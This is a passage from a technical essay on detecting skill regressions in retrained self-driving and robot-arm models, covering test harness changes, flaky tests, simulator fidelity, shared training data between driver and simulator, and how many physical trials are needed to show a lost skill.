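A simpler release rule would require only that the share of passed tests not fall. The clearest measurement of how much this rule can miss comes from outside robotics. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, studied world models, networks that predict how a scene in a video will develop. They kept the model's weights fixed and changed only the test harness, the software that feeds tests to the model and scores its answers.

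Each of the 506 tests by Huo and colleagues pairs a physically possible video with an impossible one. For instance, a barrier stops a solid object in one video, and the object passes through the barrier in the other. The model passes if it rates the possible video as more plausible. The researchers ran every test on V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, at four settings for how much of the video it could use at once. They labelled each test by how many of the four answers were right. They counted tests with two right and two wrong as inconclusive and left them out of the accuracy figure.

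| Test harness | Conclusive tests | Correct by majority | Accuracy | Labels that differ from the corrected harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a fault | 470 | 227 | 48.3% | 11 |
| Fault corrected | 470 | 228 | 48.5% | – |
| Different scoring | 442 | 226 | 51.1% | 214 |

The first revision fixed a fault that Huo and colleagues found by reading their own code. The harness had been averaging meaningless zeros into the scores. Correcting it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, but 11 tests changed their label, six for the better and five for the worse. The second revision deliberately changed which of the model's predictions counted towards the score. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points and 214 labels changed, of which 114 were regressions and 100 were improvements. The number of tests with a correct majority answer fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy rose because more tests had become inconclusive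 and dropped out of the calculation.

A rule that accuracy must not fall would have approved both revisions. Counting negative flips would have been better, but it would have missed the 43 of 114 regressions in which the majority answer stayed the same, most often because a test that had passed at all four settings now passed at three. An operator could check for this by running the cyclist scenario at four crossing speeds. A fall from four passes to three would not change the majority verdict, but it might be the first sign that the skill is degrading.

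Teams often revise their simulators and scoring code, so an operator that compares this month's candidate with last month's stored results may be measuring its own changes to the harness. In this case, such changes relabelled 42% of the tests with no change to the model. Operators therefore have to rerun the old version on the current harness, which doubles the computation for each comparison.

Huo and colleagues are cautious about generalizing this result. Their evidence comes from two revisions of one system on a set of synthetic videos, and they chose the method of comparison after seeing the effects. Nobody has shown how often a harness revision would change individual results in a driving suite this much. However, gains and losses can cancel out in any suite.

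### Running only part of the suite

Full suites take time. Waymo allows several weeks for its collision-avoidance tests on a candidate, and Kodiak has seven days for everything. An operator that retrains more often will be tempted to run only the tests most likely to fail, but to choose them it must predict where the new version has become worse.

Bombarda and colleagues tried this with conventional driver-assistance controllers. Their suite of 224 tests covered seven types of vehicle on 22 roads and took 59 hours to run. They simulated five faulty updates, including one that limited the cruise control to 10% of its braking force. Their method starts with the tests that passed by the smallest margin under the old software, on the theory that these are more likely to fail now. It reached the first failing test after three runs on average, compared with about five in random order. On the update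 that shortened the following distance, however, it needed nine runs, compared with about three in random order.

Leaving tests out was riskier than reordering them. When the seven vehicles had similar margins on a road, the method ran only the vehicle with the smallest margin and treated it as representative of the rest. For the two cruise-control updates, a cautious setting saved time and still caught every failing test. The most aggressive setting saved 26% to 30% of the running time but missed 0% to 68% of the failing tests, depending on the update. It missed the most, 17 of 25, for the update that shortened how far ahead the lane-keeping controller plans.

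Bombarda and colleagues explain that old margins predict new failures only if the update preserves the link between them, and that large changes weaken this link. Retraining a network may change its behaviour in any situation, so the link is probably even weaker for a fleet model. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews several other selection methods, which favour varied road shapes, low running costs or a high probability of collision. These criteria mostly depend on the scenario, so they will tend to select the same tests after every retraining, whatever the retraining damaged.

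Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether a language model's own outputs can show where it has become worse. They took six pairs of older and newer open models, most of them successive versions in one family with 7 to 9 billion weights, and gave them multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. For each question that the old model answered correctly, they tried to predict whether the new one would get it wrong, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from those of the old model.

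No signal was best across all tasks or updates. The new model's confidence predicted losses best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Measures of how much the model had changed helped more often on harder mathematics and on code. Combining signals rarely improved on the best single one.

Most of these signals come too late for an operator that wants to skip tests, because they require running the new version on the case, and in a closed-loop simulation that run is what the operator hoped to avoid. The old model's confidence is available beforehand, but it was an unreliable predictor of regressions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.74 and 0.84 across the five same-family updates on one set of multiple-choice questions, and between 0.44 and 0.64 on one set of programming tasks. Only some of the cases that the new model lost had been hard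 for the old one. Language models differ from driving models in many ways, so this doesn't prove that regressions in a driving network are equally hard to predict, but anyone who skips tests because a predictor marked them as safe needs to show that the predictor works.

If an operator can run only part of a suite, it is safer to spread the tests across skills than to concentrate them where failures seem likely. Suppose the earlier suite of 1,000 scenarios is sorted into 80 skill groups, one of which holds the 12 scenarios with cyclists crossing a highway. A random tenth of the suite has a 28% chance of including none of the 12. Taking two scenarios from each group requires 160 runs and guarantees that the cyclists are included. Such a sample would reveal a skill that had been lost completely, but could easily miss one that had partly declined. Huo and colleagues suggest running a small set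 of tests after every change and the full set at scheduled releases. Applied Intuition similarly recommends quick tests on every code change and a broader assessment every day.

### Results that vary between runs

The same version often gets different results on the same test even when nothing else has changed, so comparing two versions test by test can mislead. Software engineers call such tests flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists the causes for a small wheeled robot with a neural-network controller. They include rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which the simulator handles events, variation in the neural network's computing time, and delays in messages between the robot's programs.

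Estimates of the flaky test rate differ widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failed test. Waymo ran its collision-avoidance evaluation about ten times on the same software. In 95% of cases, the collision score for a group of scenarios changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group, and the score for serious injury events changed by no more than 0.6%.

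Chance variation of 1.5% is small for a group total, but it can hide failures on one kind of scenario. In a group of 370 scenarios, 1.5% is five or six. If only four scenarios in the group test cyclists crossing a highway, a version could fail all four without changing the group's score by more than chance does.

Flaky tests also create false regressions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scenarios pass 80% of the time and the rest always give the same result. Running one version twice would then produce about eight scenarios that pass the first time and fail the second (50 × 0.8 × 0.2). A team that sees eight such cases after every retraining may learn to ignore them and miss a real one. To tell them apart, the team can rerun every apparent regression several times with both versions. A scenario that still passes 80% of the time will almost never fail five times in a row, whereas one that needs a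 lost skill will.

Flaky tests are better kept in a release suite than deleted. A scenario may flicker between pass and fail because the car only just avoids a collision, and a slightly worse model would fail such a scenario first. Recording a pass rate over several runs keeps that information. The study that found 1% to 5% flakiness discarded its flaky tests, which was reasonable because its purpose was to build a dataset for training a test selector.

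### Skills that never had a test

Tests added after incidents are biased toward what earlier versions did badly, which matters particularly for detecting forgetting. A skill that has always worked causes no incidents, so nobody has a reason to write a test for it. If the old truck always braked in time for cyclists on the interstate, no safety driver took over and no engineer opened the recording. Premise 1 is therefore weakest for skills that everyone takes for granted, and safest for those that once failed or that somebody thought to list.

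Waymo's choice of collision-avoidance scenarios adds to this bias, for good reasons. The scenarios have to separate a good driver from a mediocre one, so Waymo varies the reference driver's reaction time and checks whether the failure rate in each group of scenarios changes significantly. If it doesn't, the engineers collect more scenarios. They see little point in adding many where the reference driver passes easily or can't avoid a crash, since good and mediocre drivers would get the same result. But a retrained network can fail an easy case, such as a cyclist who crosses in plain view with plenty of time for the car to stop. The method also covers only responses to other people's surprising actions, not faults such as a failed sensor. Waymo uses other methods for these cases, including hazard analysis and what it calls simulated deployments.

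In a simulated deployment, engineers run the new version against large amounts of recorded driving without first deciding which events matter. Waymo says this can reveal possible regressions. In 2020 the company was simulating millions of driverless miles a day across its testing. This approach can find a lost skill that nobody listed, if the fleet has recorded the situation. Engineers must also notice one bad moment among millions of ordinary miles. If a cyclist passed without incident in the recording, they will find the new version's mistake only through a measure such as a collision or a very small margin.

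Operators can also write tests from successes. At Kodiak, for example, a search of the archive for cyclists on highways would find the times when the old version braked well, and each could become a test with the old version's margin as the standard. This takes little work compared with staging a scene, but somebody still has to think of the search.

### When the suite becomes a training target

A suite also loses value if the team trains on it, which is tempting because a recording of a failure is a natural choice for both testing and training. Waymo, for example, trains on events that its Critic flags. If an operator tests a model on the same events it was trained on, a pass shows only that the model has learned those recordings. Replay has the same weakness. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a suite made only of replayed scenes would have shown almost nothing wrong, although the planner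 had become much worse at high-speed driving.

Reserving some scenarios for testing prevents this directly, but it leaves fewer for training, which is a particular problem for rare events because they have the fewest recordings. An operator with six recordings of cyclists on a highway must decide how many to keep out of training. Variations help somewhat, since engineers can train on one recording and test on versions of another with a different speed, position or light.

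Scenarios gradually lose their value as independent tests even if they never enter the training data. Each time a candidate fails a reserved test and engineers adjust the training until it passes, the choice of model depends a little more on that test. This is intended in progression suites, which exist to steer development, but it also happens with a regression suite that a team has used for fifty releases.

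Replacing the test scenarios between releases makes versions hard to compare. This is partly why Waymo chose a fixed set for its collision-avoidance tests over adaptive methods, which search for new scenarios where the current software is likely to fail. An operator can still compare versions on new scenarios by saving each one and running the old version on it too. But a search aimed at the new version's weak points will find cases that it fails and the old version passes, even if neither is better overall, so the operator has to search equally hard for the old version's failures.

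## Simulators as test instruments: when a simulated pass can be trusted

In its test week, a Kodiak candidate drives 100 to 200 times as far in simulation as on the road, so most of the evidence for releasing it comes from a simulator. Premise 2 requires a simulated cyclist to provoke the same late braking as a real one. If a simulator fails a sound version, engineers waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. If it passes a version that would brake late on the road, the mistake can last much longer, because people rarely investigate a pass. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) surveyed people who work on driving systems, and about half of the follow-up responses raised the concern that simulation may not capture real conditions such as changing light and sensor noise.

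### Replaying a recording

The simplest simulated test is log replay, in which engineers run a new model on a log, the record a vehicle keeps of a drive. A log contains the sensor data and, after some processing, the position of each nearby road user several times a second. In the most basic form, open-loop testing, the model receives each recorded camera frame and chooses a movement, which the test program compares with what the recorded vehicle did. The program then supplies the next recorded frame, whatever the model chose.

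A more demanding form moves the simulated vehicle to where the model steers it and redraws the view from there, while other road users follow their recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark of 800 traffic scenarios from 15 city intersections, works this way. It uses the recorded paths because they show how real people behaved.

Replay is accurate as long as the new model does what the old one did. Suppose the old version of a truck's software braked at 3 metres per second squared when it saw a cyclist crossing the highway, and the new version has not started braking at that point. Three seconds later, the new truck would be 13.5 metres further along the road than the old one, but the recorded frames would still show the view from the old truck. An open-loop test would show that the new version brakes later, but not whether the truck would have stopped in time.

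Redrawing the view puts the truck in the right place but doesn't correct the cyclist's behaviour. A real cyclist who sees that a truck isn't slowing may stop or pedal harder, but the recorded cyclist rides at the same pace as he did in front of a braking truck. Replay can also produce false collisions. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one and slows to 20 metres per second, a car recorded 30 metres behind it at 25 metres per second will drive into it within six seconds. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests exclude impacts to the rear of the car, which would remove such false alarms, but also any real crash that the car causes behind it by braking suddenly. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) compares replay to stepping into a video in which the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions".

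Open-loop replay also hides small errors that would add up on the road. A model that steers 10 centimetres too far to the right every second would be 80 centimetres off course after eight seconds. In an open-loop test, each new frame puts it back on the recorded path, so it never appears to drift. This may partly explain why open-loop scores predict driving so badly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared seven driving systems and found no correlation between their average distance from a human driver's path in open-loop tests and their scores when they steered a simulated car. Seven systems is a small sample, but *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found almost no correlation for this measure across a broad range of planners.

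Some open-loop measures correlate better with closed-loop results. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the chip company NVIDIA, measured how often a planner came within one second of a collision at intersections and found a correlation of 0.43 between the open-loop and closed-loop results. Replay is also a fair test of perception, since a model that no longer detects a cyclist in recorded images has regressed, regardless of what the truck does next.

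### Waymo's two kinds of simulated deployment

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes two ways of estimating how a version would perform if it drove in a given area without a safety driver, and calls both simulated deployments.

Engineers can re-simulate historical logs with the candidate software. This covers a lot of driving quickly, and individual developers can run it. But the further the candidate departs from what the recorded car did, the more the result depends on the simulator's assumptions about how other road users behave.

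The candidate can also drive on public roads with a trained safety driver, while engineers simulate only the moments after the driver takes over. For example, if the driver brakes for a cyclist, the simulation starts at that moment and lets the software keep driving, to check whether it would have hit the cyclist. The 419 collisions that exposed gaps in Waymo's list of scenarios came from this kind of simulation. For most of the drive, everything the model sees is real and its actions have real effects, so the simulator's errors affect only a few seconds, but those seconds determine whether the event counts as a collision.

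The result of a simulated test depends on how the simulated people respond. Waymo models both a typical human reaction and a range of possible ones, and acknowledges that the actions of pedestrians and cyclists add uncertainty. It can check the car's own behaviour more directly, for example by braking hard on a closed course and confirming that the simulated car slows in the same way.

Waymo held in 2020 that neither simulation nor real driving was enough by itself to judge readiness, and its position has changed little since. In August 2026, when it was already simulating tens of billions of miles, Waymo wrote that driving without a human in the car reveals situations that simulations might "unconsciously smooth over".

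### Simulated worlds that react

In each cycle of a closed-loop simulation, the simulator generates what the sensors would detect, and the model chooses a movement. A vehicle model then calculates how the truck responds, and the simulated road users react to its new position. The next cycle starts from the resulting scene, so an error in any of these parts carries forward.

The simulated road users can follow written rules, such as keeping a two-second gap, or they can be networks trained on recorded traffic. Rules are easy to inspect but produce only behaviour that their writers thought of. Trained road users are more varied, but behaviour that is rare in the recordings tends to be rare in the simulation too.

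The accuracy of the vehicle model matters most in emergencies. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares common simplifications with a detailed vehicle model and with real measurements, and finds that the detail required depends on how hard a scenario pushes the vehicle. Vehicles are especially difficult to model near the limits of grip. If a truck travelling at 29 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared but its simulated copy brakes at 5.5, the real truck needs 84 metres to stop and the simulated one needs 76. A version of the driving model that brakes slightly too late could then stop short of a cyclist in simulation but hit one on the road.

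Simulated images can also mislead a model. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system on a real road, in a standard simulator and in a simulator that used a Gaussian splatting reconstruction of the scene. Gaussian splatting fits many small coloured blobs to recorded camera images and can then draw the scene from new viewpoints. The system never completed the scenario in the standard simulator but completed every run in the reconstructed one. These results are preliminary, but they show that a driving system can fail simply because its surroundings look artificial.

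Reconstructed images break down when the simulated route strays too far from the original drive, because the cameras never recorded what the car would see there (Waymo, 2026). This matters for regression testing because a reconstruction becomes less accurate the more the new version's driving differs from the old version's.

World models, which are networks that predict the next sensor data from past sensor data and the vehicle's actions, avoid this by generating the missing views. Waymo announced its own in February 2026, built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can alter a scene by changing the car's route, moving other road users or typing a description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.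 The company emphasises realism, but its announcement gives no figures on how often its software behaves the same way in a generated scene as in the real one.

Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, announced a realism score of 99.7% for the simulator of Waabi, the self-driving truck company she runs. According to BetaKit's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators*, the metric compares a vehicle's driving in simulated scenarios with its driving in identical real ones. This comparison is sensible, but the score comes from the company itself, and an average can be very high even if the match is poor in a few emergencies. Wayve, a British company, makes a similar claim for its world model GAIA-3. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that early studies found GAIA-3's simulated test results close to those from real driving. Wayve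 is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models.

### Measuring agreement with reality

Engineers usually measure a simulator's fidelity with the Pearson correlation. They test several models both in simulation and in reality, and calculate how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. A value of 1 means a perfect line and 0 means no linear relationship. A simulator can have a correlation of 1 and still get every score wrong, for example by always reporting half the real success rate. This bias doesn't matter much when an operator only wants to know which of two versions is better.

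A high correlation may also come from testing models that differ greatly. Suppose a simulator's scores are typically off by 3 percentage points. If the tested models' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation will be about 0.99. If the models are successive releases with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same simulator's correlation will be about 0.32. An operator comparing releases is closer to the second case, so a correlation measured on very different models is of little use.

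Researchers also measure whether the simulator ranks models correctly. The standard measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), works on pairs of models:

violation(*i*, *j*) = the difference between the real success rates of *i* and *j* if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = the average, over all models *i*, of the largest violation(*i*, *j*)

If the old version succeeds 90% of the time on real robots and the new one 85%, but the simulator ranks the new one higher, the MMRV for the pair is 0.05, where zero is perfect. Ranking mistakes add little to the MMRV when the real difference is small, which makes sense for choosing among research models but is a problem for detecting forgetting. Suppose a new version loses a skill that 1% of trials require and is otherwise unchanged. A simulator that misses the loss and ranks the new version higher would have an MMRV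 of 0.01, which looks close to perfect.

Closed-loop results also vary from run to run. If the old version passes a scenario in 80% of runs and the new one in 70%, then with 100 runs each the difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs each, it is more than three times the standard error. That many runs are practical in simulation but not in physical trials. But repetition reduces only random error, so if the simulated truck brakes better than the real one, every run will have the same error.

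### How well driving simulators agree with the road

Luo and colleagues published one of the few direct comparisons of real and simulated driving. They took 138 real drives through intersections and 75 along curved roads and rebuilt each one in a simulator. They then measured the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane in both versions. The correlation between real and simulated values exceeded 0.9 for both measures.

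They then used the simulator to improve estimates of real performance. Their method takes the average from the real drives and corrects it using the simulator's results on those same drives and on hundreds of others. With *n* paired drives, *k* extra simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, the best possible version of this estimate has a variance equal to that of the plain average multiplied by

1 − [*k* / (*k* + *n*)] ρ²

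For the closest distance at intersections, the method reduced the variance by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have required about 807 drives instead of 138 to reach the same precision.

The method uses the paired drives to measure the simulator's error. But all of the drives came from a single driving policy, so the result doesn't show whether the correlation would hold after retraining. The simulated car probably also stayed close to the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. Luo and colleagues note that the method estimates average performance and may miss safety-critical problems. It could confirm that a new version keeps the same distance from other vehicles on average, even if that version could no longer handle cyclists.

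A simulator that correlates well with real results on one robot may not do so on another. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a four-legged robot, measuring how closely it followed speed commands. Across 200 pairs of real and simulated runs, the correlation was 0.07, so by the formula above the simulator reduced the variance by only about 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62.

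Some studies use one simulator to validate another. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* proposes a test with two four-second stages that needs less compute, and its results correlated strongly with eight-second closed-loop runs in the nuPlan simulator. This makes it a good substitute for nuPlan but provides no new evidence about whether either matches real driving.

### Ranking robot policies with video models

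Unlike trucks, which should avoid contact, robot arms have to touch things, and contact is hard to simulate. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that conventional physics simulators simulate soft objects poorly and that engineers have to rebuild each real setting by hand, down to the lighting and surface materials. Video models can instead start from a photograph of the scene.

The most thorough test for arms is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). Google DeepMind trained Veo 2, a video generator, on robot recordings to predict the images from four cameras for a given sequence of arm movements. A policy (the model that controls the robot) then acted in the generated video for eight seconds, and people judged whether it had completed the task. The study covered eight versions of one policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and repeated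 the tests on a real two-armed robot. The video model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. Comparing versions of the same policy is close to what an operator needs to do.

The researchers also edited the starting images to create situations the policies hadn't trained on, then rebuilt the scenes in reality. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble, followed by changed backgrounds, then extra toys on the table. The correlation with real success rates was 0.86. Policies were harder to tell apart on unfamiliar objects because all of them did badly. The same approach also found dangerous behaviour. When asked to grab a block quickly, a policy moved its gripper into contact with a person's hand, and when asked to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The researchers reproduced both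 failures with props, which is good evidence that a simulator can reveal a failure before it happens in reality. But these two examples do not show how many dangerous behaviours the simulator would miss.

Other studies report similarly strong agreement. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their video model preserved the ranking of policies even though it simulated the arm's movements much better than its contact with objects. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six general-purpose policies over the same 90 sessions each and reports a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates and an MMRV of 0.002. Its video model received the starting image and the sequence of actions the policy took, which is an easier test than a closed loop, where the policy has to react to generated images. The agreement also depends on GPT-5,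 which judged the videos.

Video models can underestimate or overestimate how well a policy performs. Veo made the policies look worse than they were, but the two models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than in reality. The latter comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy, so each attempt accounts for a fifth of a real average.

Simulator errors that favour weak policies are particularly harmful. *ProWorld* (2026) describes video models that turn a missed grasp into a successful lift. If a model did this for 30% of misses, an old version that really succeeds 90% of the time would score 93%, and a new version that succeeds 70% of the time would score 79%. The ranking would still be correct, but a loss of 20 points would look like 14. If the model turned every miss into a success, both versions would score 100% and the simulator would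 show no loss.

*ProWorld* adds failed attempts from a physics simulator to the video model's training data. It predicts the robot's joint positions as well as the images, because policies use both to choose their next action. Across three policies and four tasks, its results correlated at 0.95 with real success rates. Recordings of failures are therefore useful for training the simulator, even if an operator never trains the robot on them.

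### When the model and the simulator make the same mistake

The hardest case for premise 2 is when the simulator's road users and the retrained model learned from the same recordings. Suppose a fleet has 200 recordings of cyclists crossing a highway, and in nearly all of them the old version braked early and the cyclist got across safely. The new version might learn from these that cyclists always clear the lane in time, and start to brake later. A simulated cyclist trained on the same recordings will also clear the lane, so the new version passes. On the road, a real cyclist might drop something and stop in the lane, and the new version could brake too late.

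Fidelity figures won't reveal this problem because they average over many scenes, most of them ordinary traffic. If a simulator gets 5% of rare events wrong overall, but 60% of the events that a new model has also learned wrongly, it will catch only 40% of the regressions in that group. Premise 2 depends on this second error rate, which no published study measures.

The overlap is plausible in practice. According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry learn only from the road data their companies collect. Waymo's own system shares even more. In December 2025, the company wrote that the same Waymo Foundation Model powered its Driver, its Simulator and its Critic, which judges the driving. Waymo adapts the model separately to each job, so the three may not make identical mistakes. But if the shared model misunderstood how cyclists behave, the Driver could brake late, the simulated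 cyclist could get out of the way and the Critic could find nothing wrong. Waymo presents the Critic as a safeguard against the Driver "grading its own homework", but it would be a better safeguard if it learned from different data.

There are good replies to this worry. Waymo's newer simulator may be able to simulate events the fleet has never seen, because it builds on Genie 3, whose training videos go far beyond the fleet's recordings. It is less clear how well it predicts what people do in those events, since a simulated cyclist can look realistic without behaving realistically. Engineers can also write the rare behaviour into the test themselves, for instance by making the cyclist stop halfway across. Such a test doesn't depend on the recordings, but someone has to think of the behaviour first, which is the problem behind premise 1.

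The simulated cyclist doesn't have to be accurate for the test to show a change. Comparing the two versions' margins would reveal the late braking even if the cyclist clears the lane both times. Measuring margins makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, as long as the simulator includes a cyclist and engineers treat a smaller margin as a warning.

Operators can also reduce the overlap by keeping the simulator's data separate. They could train the simulated road users on recordings from another source, or set aside some of the fleet's rare events for the simulator only. If they retrain the simulator along with the fleet model, they also need to run the old fleet model in the new simulator, for the same reason as with the scoring code that Huo and colleagues revised.

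An operator can also check a simulator test by giving it a model that ought to fail. Engineers could train a version without recordings of highway cyclists, confirm on a closed course that it brakes late for a dummy cyclist, and then run it in the simulator. If it passes, a candidate that had lost the skill by accident would probably pass too. Each skill takes a training run and some closed-course time, so an operator could do this for a few dozen skills but not for every situation on the road.

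## Physical trials of robot policies: how many attempts show that a skill is lost

Operators of self-driving vehicles need simulators because they can't stage thousands of highway emergencies. A robot arm can attempt its real task on a test bench, where a failure usually does no more harm than dropping a cup. The contact and camera images are real, which removes one doubt about premise 2. But an arm running a good model also drops the cup now and then, so a tester needs enough attempts to tell whether a new version is worse or the failures are due to chance.

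### How testers score an attempt

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compared general-purpose policies, pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, with policies trained from scratch on one task. The comparison used 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. For every starting position, a tester ran each policy once, in random order, without knowing which one was running. To reproduce each starting position, the tester laid a picture of the desired scene over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched.

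An operator can use the same design with the old and new versions. If the two run back to back, a change in the light or wear on the gripper affects both about equally. Hiding which version is running matters because a tester who expects the new one to be better might score a sloppy fold as a success. For a robot that drives or walks to its work, the starting position also includes where the base stands, so it is harder to reproduce.

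Testers also make mistakes. The institute had a second group of people check about 27% of nearly 2,700 recorded attempts. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases, and with the original answers to 6.25% of the more detailed questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple.

The definition of success also has to stay the same from one version to the next. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found no two with the same criterion. One method counts a grasp as a success if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation. In a third, the controller determines when it has turned an object far enough, and the researchers measure the error at that moment. Under that last rule, retraining could change when the error is measured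 as well as how well the hand performs.

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend describing how a policy fails as well as how often. This helps reveal behaviour shifts, since two versions that each succeed nine times in ten could fail differently, one by leaving a cup in place and the other by breaking it.

### Why ten attempts are too few

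Many robotics papers score each task on about ten attempts. A 95% confidence interval shows how little that establishes. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p̂* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval, a common choice for success rates, runs between

[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In ten trials, nine successes give an interval of 60% to 98% and eight give 49% to 94%, according to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). These intervals overlap so much that a version that scores 8 out of 10 could easily be as good as one that scores 9. *HAF-VLA* (2026), which tests a humanoid robot policy on ten real attempts per task, also reports such intervals and warns against treating differences between methods as statistically significant.

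Suppose retraining cuts an arm's true success rate at hanging up cups from 90% to 80%, and the operator tries each version ten times. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two success rates, the difference would be significant at the 5% level if the old version succeeded ten times and the new one six times or fewer. Results that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time, so this trial would nearly always miss the regression.

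Overlapping intervals do not prove that two versions are equally good. The Toyota researchers point out that a direct test of the difference can distinguish two policies even when their intervals overlap.

### The number of attempts a loss requires

An operator has to choose two error rates before calculating a sample size. One is the chance of raising an alarm when the new version is just as good, and the other is the chance of missing a real fall. With a 5% one-sided false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall (its power), the number of attempts per version is approximately

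*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates of the old and new versions. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the two error rates. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, so *n* is 6.18 × 25, or about 155. Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of attempts.

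For 50 skills this comes to 7,750 attempts with the new version alone. If an attempt and the reset after it take two minutes, one arm would need 258 hours and ten arms about 26. A company with a large test laboratory could manage that, but it would be a heavy burden on a weekly release. The old version needs the same number of attempts unless the operator reuses its earlier results, which would lose the protection of running the two versions side by side.

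The calculation also does not account for the number of comparisons. If no skill has changed, 50 tests with a 5% false alarm rate produce 2.5 false alarms on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each skill gets a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which considerably raises the number of attempts needed.

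| True fall in success rate | Attempts per version for one skill | Per skill, corrected for 50 skills | New version, all 50 skills, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 14 | 33 | 1,650 |
| 90% to 70% | 47 | 116 | 5,800 |
| 90% to 80% | 155 | 387 | 19,350 |
| 90% to 85% | 538 | 1,345 | 67,250 |

One way to use fewer attempts is to test every skill without the correction, then retest only the skills that raised an alarm, using fresh attempts. If no skill has changed, the second round adds about 390 attempts on average and leaves an expected 0.125 false alarms. However, a real fall in success rate from 90% to 80% must now trigger an alarm in both rounds, so the chance of detecting it drops from 80% to 64%.

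A skill that has vanished completely is much easier to detect. If the old version succeeds 90% of the time, an equally good new version has a one in a thousand chance of failing three times in a row. Three attempts at each of 50 such skills, or 150 in total, would therefore reveal every skill that had dropped to zero, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. Losses this severe do happen, as with Zhu and colleagues' arm that could no longer hang up a cup. Skills that were already unreliable need more attempts. If the old version succeeds half the time, it takes ten failures in a row to reach the same confidence.

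For robot arms, satisfying premise 2 takes few trials if a skill has disappeared but many if it has become somewhat less reliable. Even the smaller loss may matter to an operator, because an arm that packs 1,000 orders a day would fail on 100 more of them if its success rate fell from 90% to 80%.

Researchers sometimes recommend fewer attempts than this. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, suggests at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences of less than ten percentage points, because this narrows the interval around a 50% success rate to about ten points either way. But that interval applies to a single policy, and a comparison has to allow for chance in both policies' results. With 100 attempts per version, an operator would detect a fall from 90% to 80% only about 64% of the time, and a fall from 90% to 85% about 28% of the time.

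Testing both versions from the same starting positions can reduce the number of attempts needed. If a cup at the edge of the table is hard for both versions, their results there tend to agree, so the comparison depends mainly on the positions where they differ. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 81 pairs instead of 155.

Harder starting positions can also reduce the number of attempts needed. For a skill that almost always works, a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the failures but takes more than 1,800 attempts per version to detect. If the same weakness lowers success from 70% to 50% on awkwardly placed objects, 72 attempts per version are enough. For a similar reason, the Toyota researchers aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. Harder positions help only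 if the new version's weakness is more pronounced in them.

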